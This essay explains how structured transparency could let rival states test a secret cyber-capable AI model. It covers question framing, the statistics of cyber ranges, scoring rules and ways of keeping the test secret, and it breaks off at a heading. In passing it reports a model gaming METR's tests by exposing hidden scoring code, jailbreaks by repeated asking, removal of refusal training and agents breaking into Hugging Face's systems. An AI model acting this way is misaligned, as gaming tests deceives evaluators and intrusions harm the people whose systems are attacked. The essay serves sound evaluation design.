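# Structured transparency: answering specific questions about secret AI models

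## What structured transparency is and what problem it addresses

Structured transparency is a framework for controlling the flow of information so that agreed parties learn only agreed facts and use them only for agreed purposes. It grew out of work on data privacy, where a typical problem is how to let medical researchers learn from patients' records without giving them the records. Its developers have since applied it to artificial intelligence. The owners of the most capable AI models mostly keep them secret, but outsiders want to know what those models can do. The framework gives both sides a vocabulary and some tools for answering outsiders' questions without revealing the models.

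The problem is clearest between states that do not trust each other. Suppose one state owns a model with strong cyber skills, meaning that it can find weaknesses in computer systems and write code to exploit them. A rival wants to know how strong the model is, for example whether it could break into an electricity company's network with no human help. The owner will not hand the model over, and the rival has no reason to take the owner's word. In this example, the rival is the asking state and the owner is the answering state. The example is hypothetical, since nobody has reported an exchange of this kind between real rivals, but companies and outside testers already face milder forms of the same obstacles.

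The answering state most wants to protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. They also give national security as a reason for secrecy, and that reason matters more here. Owners also hide the model's internal design, their training methods, and the intermediate numbers the model produces as it runs, since an outsider might use those numbers to reconstruct the model.

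The asking state also needs to keep its evaluations secret. An evaluation tests what a model can do, and consists of a set of tasks, a way of running them and a way of scoring the results. If the model's owner sees the tasks beforehand, the owner can train the model on them, and the score is no longer a good measure of the model's abilities. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student who has peeked at the exam paper. Tasks that test cyber skills can also be dangerous. A serious test might contain working attack tools, unfixed flaws in real software, or a replica of a network the asking state fears losing. Sending such a test to a rival would give it tools for an attack and show it what to target.

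Bucknall and colleagues put the conflict in set notation, which a slight simplification makes easier to read. Each side has a set of things that it wants to hide from the other, and a set of things that it needs from the other before the evaluation can go ahead. A privacy problem exists when

Hide(owner) ∩ Need(evaluator) ≠ ∅, or Hide(evaluator) ∩ Need(owner) ≠ ∅,

that is, when one side needs something that the other side hides. If both overlaps contain something, the problem is mutual. In the cyber case they both do. The asking state needs to know exactly which model it is testing and would like to probe it closely; the answering state will surely want to know what code a rival proposes to run next to its most valuable file. The definition also counts assurances as information, such as the assurance that the owner has not already seen the test.

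Until very recently, one side took the risk, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. Either the owner sent the model to the tester, or the tester sent the questions to the owner, perhaps through an API, an online interface that returns the model's answers without releasing the weights. An API protects the weights fairly well, but every question passes through the owner's machines. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and not on the part that the benchmark's makers keep fully secret. Companies and friendly testers can address this risk with contracts and promises not to log the questions, but rival states have no court that would enforce such a contract.

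### The problems behind the refusal

The framework traces refusals like these to a few recurring problems, all rooted in the copy problem. Once someone shares information, the recipient can keep it, reuse it or pass it on, and the sender usually has no technical means of preventing that. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Cebere and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of DukeMTMC, a public dataset containing images of ordinary people. Its publishers withdrew it after a controversy over what others were doing with it, but copies and derived datasets stayed freely available online and researchers went on publishing papers. The problem also grows with the size of the group. If n parties all share with one another, they create n(n − 1) sender–recipient relationships, which means two for a pair of states and ninety for ten. No technique recovers control of a copy that someone else already holds, but it can work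 to let the other side learn the fact it needs without receiving the underlying information.

That is hard because proving one fact often reveals others, which is called the bundling problem. A barman who checks a driver's licence to see whether a customer is old enough to drink also learns the customer's height and eye colour. The customer cannot cut out the date of birth and show only that, because the rest of the card makes the date believable. Similarly, the asking state may want to know only whether the model can take over a certain kind of network unaided. The obvious proof is a full record of the model doing it, but that record would also reveal the answering state's methods step by step.

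There is also an edit problem, in which whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before sending it on and the recipient cannot tell. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) considers someone who receives an audited model and wants proof that nobody has modified it since the audit. The answering state has a motive to alter what it sends, by submitting a weaker model or changing the score.

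A trusted third party, such as a neutral inspectorate, could hold both the weights and the test, run the test on the model and announce the result. But the inspectorate would then know more than either state, so it would need an overseer, and that overseer would need one too. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. It makes the arrangement almost unworkable between rivals, because an agency that held one state's best model and another's attack tools would be a very attractive target for spies, and each state would suspect the other of having people inside.

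The 2020 text that introduced the framework lists the copy, bundling and recursive oversight problems, while the abstract of its later revision lists the copy, bundling, edit and recursive enforcement problems. "Recursive oversight" and "recursive enforcement" both refer to the problem of who oversees the overseer. Only the edit problem is new, and it matters to anyone dealing with an adversary.

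### The five components

The framework addresses these problems with five properties that an information flow can have. An information flow is the path from secret inputs, through a computation, to an answer that someone receives. Bluemke and colleagues explain the properties using the example of a letter, where the letter is the data and its delivery is the computation.

Input privacy means that those who run or take part in a computation do not see the others' inputs. The envelope provides it for the letter by hiding the contents from the postman. Input privacy covers what goes into the flow and what happens along the way, but not the output. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency* gives the example of a letter addressed to the postman's own mother, who reads it aloud to him without violating input privacy. In the cyber case, input privacy keeps the weights from the asking state and the test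 from the answering state. One way to provide it is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that encrypts the data it works on so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Purely cryptographic methods also exist.

Output privacy means that the recipient of an answer cannot work back from it to the secret inputs. An envelope does not hide a letter from its recipient, so the letter-writer has to leave out sensitive details. Hiding the inputs does not guarantee output privacy. OpenMined imagines a survey in which 1,000 students have an average age of 27, and a repeat of the survey without one student gives 26.98. Anyone who has both averages can calculate the two totals and subtract one from the other to find that the missing student is about 47 (OpenMined mistakenly gives 20). Likewise, the asking state must not be able to reconstruct the model's weights or methods from the results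 it collects.

Hidden inputs need input verification, which is evidence that they are what their owner says they are, like the signature on a letter. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* discusses how a police officer who only needs to know that a driver is of legal age could trust a card that said only "yes". Cryptographic signatures and proofs can make such a card believable, because the officer can rely on who signed it instead of how the whole document looks. For the cyber model, input verification means evidence that the model being tested is the one the asking state is worried about, not a weaker substitute.

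Output verification means having evidence that the answer came from the agreed computation. The wax seal on the letter provides this kind of evidence by showing that nobody has tampered with the contents. Some accounts, including OpenMined's, also use the term for whether an algorithm is accurate or fair, but the narrower sense is the useful one here. The asking state needs evidence that the score it receives came from running its own test on the agreed model, and that nobody changed the test code or the score on the way.

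The last property is flow governance, which covers the rules on who can approve, change or stop the flow, and whatever enforces them. In the letter analogy, the letter travels in a safe with a combination lock. OpenMined distinguishes control by one party, control by consensus, where every party has a veto, and threshold schemes, where an agreed share of the parties can act together. Two rival states would presumably insist on vetoes, because if either could change the arrangement alone, it could switch off the other four properties without telling anyone.

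Not every information flow needs all five components. A company that analyses customers' electricity meters has to protect the readings, but nobody gains by faking them, so verification hardly matters. Between rival states all five matter, and the components conflict. Testers normally trust a model because they can examine it, and trust a result because they can check how it was produced. Input privacy prevents both. Bluemke and colleagues point out that privacy on its own can leave recipients with information they cannot rely on. A scheme that hid the weights perfectly but proved nothing about them would suit the answering state and be useless to the asking state.

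The letter is a slightly misleading picture of a model test because it is a messaging flow, in which information travels from sender to recipient unchanged. In a service-provider flow, one party passes information to another, who processes it and returns a result, as when a bank turns an applicant's records into a credit score. An aggregation flow combines information from many sources into a summary, as a census does. A model test is a service-provider flow because the evaluator submits tasks, the owner's model works on them, and results come back. (If the two states agree to release only an overall score, the test also involves aggregation.) A signature protects a message because any change to the message makes the signature invalid, but a test is meant to turn its inputs into something else. Signing the test files therefore proves nothing about the score, and the parties need evidence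 about the computation itself.

### Where the framework comes from

Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel, Claudia Ghezzou Cuervas-Mons and Allan Dafoe set out the framework in 2020. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed the name. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had already argued for the underlying idea, which she called "contextual integrity". She held that people who complain about privacy mostly object to information flowing where the norms of the situation do not allow it, not to its being shared at all. Hall and colleagues describe structured transparency as an extension of her view, in which the five components specify in more detail what a flow can guarantee.

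Trask also belongs to OpenMined, which since its founding in 2017 has developed PySyft, open-source software that lets one party run computations on another party's data without seeing it. In the Syft 0.5 paper, Hall and colleagues used it for a small exchange structured like a model test, in which one party's private images, handwritten digits from a standard dataset, were run through another party's private image-recognition model. The data owner ran the early layers of the model on its own machine, encrypted the intermediate result and sent it to the model's owner, who computed the rest without decrypting it. Giving the data owner more layers cut the time from 4.17 seconds to 97 milliseconds and the encrypted message from about 270 to 140 kilobytes. It also revealed more of the model, and Hall and colleagues warn that sharing too many layers exposes the model to theft. The weakest component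 was output verification, because the data owner had to rely on the authority that had issued the model owner's credentials, and rival states have no such authority in common.

The 2023 paper by Bluemke and colleagues applied the framework to AI governance. It sketches how outsiders might examine a secret model, how users might check that the model answering them is the one an auditor approved, how a company might monitor a therapy chatbot without reading the conversations, and how several parties might control one model jointly. For outside scrutiny, it assigns the components much as the cyber case does, including proof of which version the evaluators tested. The paper reports no experiments, and the closest practical example it cites is a Christchurch Call project in which Twitter, Microsoft and the American, French and New Zealand governments planned to let civil-society researchers audit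 recommender systems through PySyft. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) later reported the first tests of a proprietary model in which neither side saw the other's secret. The model was a frontier-class one from Google DeepMind's Gemini family.

### Means and ends

Structured transparency is a framework for making information go where the parties have decided it should go, but it does not make that decision for them. According to Bluemke and colleagues, the first question is who should be able to know what, when, and what they may then do with the knowledge. A well-built information flow can still serve a bad purpose. For example, a company could analyse its users' behaviour under flawless encryption, learn nothing about any individual, and use the findings to manipulate them all.

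OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) is optimistic about structured transparency. It compares the approach to a drug-sniffing dog, which tells the guards at a venue whether a bag contains drugs while keeping everything else in the bag private. It argues that, with the right technology, people would no longer need to ask whether to trust a particular researcher with sensitive material, only "should this question be answered?" and whether this is the right way to ask it.

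That simplifies matters for the researchers the statement is about. Its main example is whether use of an AI system correlates with mental health problems. The answer concerns millions of users and reveals little about the system. The asking state's question, however, is about the secret itself. A rival learns what to defend from an honest "yes, it can break into such networks", and may learn from an honest "no" that it can act more boldly. The agreed answer can therefore do harm even if nothing else leaks, and input and output privacy cannot remove that harm.

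States have accepted that kind of exposure before. Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which left their missile silos visible to each other's satellites and accepted inspections, with limits on how often and how closely inspectors could look, because each gained more from the other's disclosures than it lost from its own. The two governments first settled what each was willing to let the other know. Both could specify the number of missiles in the ground in advance, but how good an AI model is at hacking is a much less definite question.

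## Framing a question about a rival's cyber-capable model

Governments worried about a rival's AI model usually start with a question like "how dangerous is it?", which is too vague for any exchange to answer. It doesn't specify which version of the model it concerns, who is in danger or what would count as danger, so two honest experts could look at the same evidence and give opposite answers. Before exchanging any information, the two states have to agree on the inputs, the computation to run on them and the form of the answer.

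A state must make a series of choices to turn its worry about a rival's model into a question a computer can answer. Suppose it fears a break-in at its electricity companies. The question then concerns one skill, attacking computer networks. If the state mainly fears that the model could do this without an expert at the keyboard, nobody may steer the model during the test. The state will not offer a real network for the model to attack, so it builds a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers measure attack skills. Then it decides how far into the network the model must get, how many tries it gets and how many of them must succeed.

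Each choice also leaves out part of the original concern. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules. They point out that even if a state proved beyond doubt that a model scores below some threshold on a risk test, others would still need a separate analysis of whether that threshold has much to do with the danger. Cryptography can't settle that, so if the asking state picks the wrong test, it gets a well-protected answer that doesn't address its concern.

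A precisely worded question also needs the right inputs to be answerable. When autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one outside team investigated. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the team had three researchers, six days in OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not answer any question that required fresh runs of it.

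### Seven kinds of question

The table sorts an asking state's likely questions by how an exchange could handle them. "Directly" applies only if the answering state submits the right model and lets it perform at full strength, and both conditions need separate evidence.

| Question | Inputs | Answer | Can an exchange answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model pass a threshold on a stated test? | The model, the test, the pass mark | Yes or no | Directly |
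| Is it better than ours? | The rival's model, a test, the asking state's own score on that test | Higher, lower or too close to call | Directly, but only for that test |
| Has it improved since the last test? | The current model, the same test and settings, the earlier score | Yes or no, or the change in score | Directly, if the test has stayed secret |
| Do its safeguards refuse stated requests? | The model with safeguards on, a list of requests | Share of requests refused | Only with other evidence that the public version has the same safeguards |
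| Did its training data contain stated material? | The training data and records, the material | Yes or no | Only with other evidence that the records are complete |
| How much computing power runs it? | Chip counts, power readings, activity logs | A range | Only with other evidence, from inspectors or sensors |
| Does the rival have no stronger model? | Every model the rival holds | Yes or no | Not at all |

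A state that wants to know whether a rival's model is better than its own can run its own model at home on the same test and enter only the score. The answer may depend on the choice of test, though. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from the leading companies in mid-2026. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. On 70 short, separate hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On AISI's cyber ranges, it only got as far as a model almost seven months older. A state whose own model fell between those two levels could be told that GLM-5.2 was better on one test and worse on the other.

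Asking whether a model has improved is easier because its score can be compared with an earlier one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares two OpenAI models on the same 226 offensive security challenges. The newer model solved 86 (38%), and the older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%). The comparison is valid only while the challenges stay secret from the models' owner.

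A high refusal rate gives the asking state some evidence of what criminals could get out of the public version of the model, but no evidence of what the rival's own hackers could get. The answering state holds the model's weights, and according to AISI, whoever holds the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Even for the public version, a list of refused requests covers only those requests in that wording. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that AISI had found some way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. AISI's testers got past occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, by simply asking again a few times. The agreed computation should therefore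 specify how many times to put each request to the model.

The asking state might want to know whether the rival trained its model on stolen plans of a power network. If the model reproduces the plans, they were almost certainly in the training data, but if it doesn't, they may still have been, because models don't reproduce everything they were trained on. Ruling this out requires a search through the training data, plus evidence that these data, and no others, produced the model's weights. Baker and colleagues treat that evidence as a separate verification task, which is to check that a model was trained the way its owner claims.

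Computing power matters because it limits how many copies of the model can attack at once, but testing the model does not reveal how much a rival has. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-technology way to find out, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Measuring power use could also help, though they doubt it can reliably show what chips are doing when a state is trying to hide it.

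### Why a test cannot rule out a stronger model

The last question in the table is probably the one the asking state most wants answered. It fails because a test covers only the model that the answering state submits. If that state keeps a stronger model elsewhere, even a flawless test of the weaker one gives a true answer without making the asking state any safer.

Baker and colleagues make the same division in terms of computing power. The state reports its declared uses, and outsiders can check that the report is accurate. Ruling out undeclared uses requires showing that the known data centres are fully accounted for and that no hidden ones exist. Scher and Thiergart sketch how to do this accounting. Inspectors first locate the chips. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the inspectors check it, partly by re-running a sample of the work in a data centre that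 both states trust. If the register passes these checks, the unexplained chip-hours may be too few to have trained a powerful model.

Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to spread its training over many small sites, and they think a mutually trusted data centre would be very hard to arrange. Baker and colleagues judge that states could evade the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially. Both groups' proposals concern work on thousands of high-end chips over several months, so a modest amount of extra training to improve an existing model's hacking skills might go unnoticed. Whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and ordinary spying need less preparation than the technical methods. Together, these measures can make a hidden model less likely, but they can't produce a "no" as definite as a test score.

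The asking state can sometimes refute the claim that the submitted model is the strongest available to the rival, even if it can't confirm it. Any state can download the best open-weight model, so if the submitted model does worse than that one on the range, the claim is false. This check takes the asking state a few runs at home, and it catches only crude cheating.

### What each question needs to see

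How much access the asking state needs also depends on the kind of question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of the audited model they could see, how many queries they could make and how large the auditor was. For an auditor estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, more queries and a larger network helped more than seeing the model's internals. Another auditor had to catch a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to a different one, and seeing the internal layers was decisive for that task.

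The audited models in both tasks were small and trained by the researchers for the purpose, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model. Still, a success rate on a cyber range is also an average over many tries. This suggests that a state that only wants to know whether a model passes a threshold should negotiate for more runs before access to the model's internal numbers. The answering state should find extra runs much easier to grant.

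### The question in the hypothetical exchange

The asking and answering states from the earlier example settle on a threshold question. Does the answering state's model complete the asking state's 32-step simulated network attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts? The exchange is hypothetical, but the numbers come from real tests. In full, the two states agree on the following:

- The model is one identified version, with its safeguards off.
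- The test is the asking state's own cyber range. It starts with a foothold inside the network and ends, 32 steps later, with control of all of it.
- The model makes ten attempts without human help, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes).
- The answer is "yes" if at least three attempts reach the end and "no" otherwise. It carries the date and the model version, and it expires after three months or as soon as the answering state has a newer version.

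The range resembles "The Last Ones", which AISI built to test models from several companies. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a simulated attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The pass mark of 3 in 10 therefore represents a model about as good as the first one that completed the whole attack.

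A month later the institute tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, a version saved after further training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Under the rule in the hypothetical exchange, 2 of 10 is a "no" and 3 of 10 is a "yes".

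The question specifies a token budget because models do better when they can work for longer. An AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models and found that each tenfold increase in token budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. If the two states didn't agree on a budget, the answering state could get a "no" just by stopping each attempt early.

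GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 now nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that went to completion, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it on first use, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A real state asking the question would want a range closer to Zero Energy, because on one like The Last Ones the answer would probably be "yes" for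 any leading model.

### What ten attempts can show

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of success. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can find the way in on one attempt and wander off on the next. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same true probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of exactly *k* successes in 10 is then

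C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. To get the chance of a "yes", add up the chances of 0, 1 and 2 successes and subtract the total from 1. For a model with a true rate of 10%, these are 0.349, 0.387 and 0.194, which add up to 0.930. The chance of at least three successes is therefore about 7%.

| True success rate | Chance of at least 3 successes in 10 | Chance of at least 15 successes in 50 |
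|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 32% | 6% |
| 30% | 62% | 55% |
| 40% | 83% | 95% |
| 60% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Ten attempts separate weak models from strong ones quite well, and a model that succeeds 60% of the time will almost never get a "no". The answers are less reliable for models in between. A model with a true success rate of 20% gets a "yes" about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% gets a "no" more than a third of the time. Fifty attempts with the same proportional pass mark give reliable answers for models with true rates of 20% and 40%, but a model whose true rate equals the pass mark has a roughly even chance of either answer, however many attempts it makes.

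Price shouldn't limit the test to ten runs. In its comparison of open and closed models, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices, so fifty such runs would cost about $4,250. Running the model under heavy secrecy will cost more, but the asking state would be paying to settle a matter of national security.

A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. A model with true success rate *p* fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^10, which equals 5% when *p* is about 26%. If the rival used a model with a 26% success rate against ten similar networks, it would have a 95% chance of getting into at least one. A model would have to fail 59 times in a row to bring the upper limit on its success rate below 5%.

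The same arithmetic applies to the jump from 3 to 6 successes between the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. If the checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer one would get six or more about 18% of the time. The results on The Last Ones alone are therefore weak evidence of improvement. AISI also had other evidence, because the newer checkpoint finished a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

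None of this shows whether the range is a fair sample of the networks the asking state worries about. If the range contains a kind of flaw the model is unusually good at finding, running more attempts only gives a more precise measure of that skill.

### When the scoring rule decides the answer

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models handle long tasks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software work. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated repeatedly. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret scoring tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

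METR (2026) published what happens under different ways of scoring those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

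METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Suppose two states had agreed on the question "is the model's time horizon longer than 24 hours?" without saying how to treat cheating. For the same model and the same runs, the answer based on the best estimate would be "no" under the first rule and "yes" under the other two. Each state could reasonably argue for the rule that suited it.

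Cyber tests make the problem worse, because much of hacking is exploiting unintended flaws. Zero Energy had such a flaw. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI counted the runs as solved and published the mistake along with the results. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment, so someone applying it strictly might have counted those runs as failures.

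The two states should therefore settle such cases before either knows the result. In the hypothetical exchange, a reasonable rule would allow any attack on the simulated network, including one its builders had not anticipated, but count an attempt as failed if the model tampered with the scoring software or read its files. The states should also decide whether a model succeeds if it gains full control by a shortcut, without completing all 32 steps. The shortcut should count if the asking state wants to know whether its network would be taken over.

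The states also need to agree on how to count interrupted runs. One of GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, so its score is 11 out of 11 completed runs, not 11 out of 12. This is not a concern between a friendly institute and a company, but a rival state that wanted the answer to be "no" could cut the power whenever its model came close to finishing. Counting every interrupted attempt as a success would remove that incentive, but the asking state could then interrupt runs to get a "yes". The states could instead repeat interrupted attempts up to a fixed number and void the test if there are more.

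### Why the answer needs an expiry date

A test result applies to a specific version of a model at a specific time. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had the same name as the one the institute had tested a month earlier. The institute concluded that a model's abilities can improve notably between versions, without a new release. Settings matter as much as the name. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, and AISI ran the Astra models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" alone would not identify what either group tested.

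That is why the answer in the hypothetical exchange expires when the answering state has a newer version. It also expires after a set period, because people find better ways to use a model even if its weights never change, and because the asking state may not hear about a newer version. AISI's time-horizon work suggests how long that period should be. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. A length that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months, so at 4.7 months per doubling it reaches about 2.4 times its starting value in half a year and 5.9 times in a year. A state that could accept 50% growth would let answers stand for 4.7 × log₂ 1.5 months, or a little under three.

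This is a rough guide, because the trend comes from short, self-contained tasks and a handful of models, and the institute does not offer it as a forecast. Its estimate in November 2025 was eight months per doubling, which would allow nearly five months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, so three months may be too long.

A "no" goes out of date much faster than a "yes". A model that could complete the attack in March can still complete it in September, if the network hasn't changed. A "no" becomes unreliable as soon as the rival trains a better model, and it can become unreliable even if the rival does nothing. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects open-weight models to reach abilities comparable to the Astra models during 2027. Once anyone can download such a model, the rival's own score hardly matters.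 In December 2026, Haigh also advised British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### From a simulated network to a defended one

If the answer is "yes", the asking state learns that the model can take over a network resembling the range when it starts inside and nobody is actively defending the network. It does not learn whether the model can break in and then avoid notice throughout the attack, as a real intruder must. The Last Ones had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, and said that it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

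Zero Energy only partly closed that gap. It had separate zones for office, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. But no security team watched the network, and the builders had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and ran entirely on local machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh as saying that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

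However, he didn't think the range was easier than real life in every respect. Many working company networks may be less secure than Zero Energy, and he considered it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British ones unaided. The asking state can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a rival's model could do. Its own range may lack the protections of its best networks, but it may also be better maintained than the neglected networks a rival would attack first.

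A "no" can mislead if the model fails before it reaches the part of the test that matters. The institute's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Similarly, a 32-step attack on a company network tests whether a model can take over an electricity company's offices, so success would not show whether it could then switch off the power. To learn that, a state worried about its electricity supply would have to build another range with control equipment and start the model there with the office network already under its control.

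## Keeping the model and the test secret while the test runs

To run the ten attempts, the two states have to put the model and the range on the same computer. Whoever controls an ordinary computer can copy anything on it, so whose secret is at risk depends on whose computer they use.

Bucknall and colleagues found that schemes for giving outsiders access to commercial models rarely take the evaluator's privacy into account, which puts the test at risk. Hiding the tasks may not be enough, since a developer who knows only the scoring method can build a model to satisfy it.

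Test material also leaks by accident. *Double Blind Evals* cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in the training of roughly half of the 31 models they tested. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that such leaks inflate scores more in larger models, the ones states worry about most.

A state could accept the leak and write a new test each time. That is feasible for a list of questions, but not for a range like Zero Energy, which takes months to build.

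### Six ways to run the test

The table compares the main options for the hypothetical exchange. The slowdowns in the last two rows come from models far smaller than the ones at issue.

| Arrangement | What the answering state sees | What the asking state sees | What they must trust | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through the owner's interface, with a no-logging contract | Every query and answer | The model's answers | The owner's promise not to keep records | None |
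| A copy of the weights for the evaluator | Nothing of the test | The whole model, permanently | The evaluator's promise to delete it | None |
| A supervised room on the owner's premises | Whatever reaches its machines | Whatever the guards allow | The guards and the room's equipment | None, but slow to arrange |
| Secure enclave | The agreed answer | The agreed answer | The chip makers and the software both sides have checked | Usually 1–20% |
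| Secure multi-party computation | The agreed answer | The agreed answer | The mathematics, and usually that everyone follows the protocol | Minutes per token written |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted queries, their length and the running time | The model's answers | The mathematics, and the owner to run the right model | Minutes per token written |

If the test uses the owner's interface, the range can stay on the asking state's machines, and only the model's commands and the range's replies cross the border. But the answering state can read every reply, and ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each would give it a detailed map of the range. A no-logging contract doesn't help much, because nobody can prove that a log does not exist.

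Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, propose a way to hide the queries without moving the weights. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a table of numbers derived from the text, *E*, by a table of weights, *W*. In their scheme, *E* stays on a protected machine that the tester controls. The machine adds a random table *M* and sends the sum to the owner's processors, which return

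(*E* + *M*)*W* = *EW* + *MW*.

The protected machine then subtracts *MW* to get the true result. It can calculate *MW* without knowing *W* because it makes each *M* by mixing the rows of a fixed table, and the owner has already multiplied that table by *W*. In tests, attackers on the owner's side could reconstruct an average of 1.34% of the tokens, down from more than 97.5% without the masking. The masking did not change the model's output.

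The scheme assumes that both sides follow the protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from it. This arithmetic alone doesn't protect the weights, because the protected machine ends up with both *E* and *EW*, and a tester who recorded enough such pairs could solve linear equations for *W*. Huang and colleagues prevent that by allowing only a minimal, checked program on the machine, so the owner still relies on an enclave.

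Giving the evaluator a copy of the weights keeps the test completely secret and lets the evaluator study the model's internals. Some evaluators get this access for safety work, but most of them have close ties to the developer. *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving unencrypted frontier weights just to keep a benchmark secret. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of giving outside evaluators access, including theft of the model and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Both would be almost certain if the evaluator and the developer were in rival states.

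Testing in a supervised room avoids the need to copy the model. The testers travel to the owner's premises, as the team that investigated OpenAI's agents did, and work under guard without phones or a network connection. This protects the weights fairly well. The test is less safe, because it runs on or next to machines that the owner supplied and could have fitted with hidden storage. If the testers bring their own machines, the owner has the same worry about the weights. A supervised room is probably more useful for housing an enclave than for replacing one, since people can look for things that software cannot detect, such as an extra cable.

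### How an enclave works

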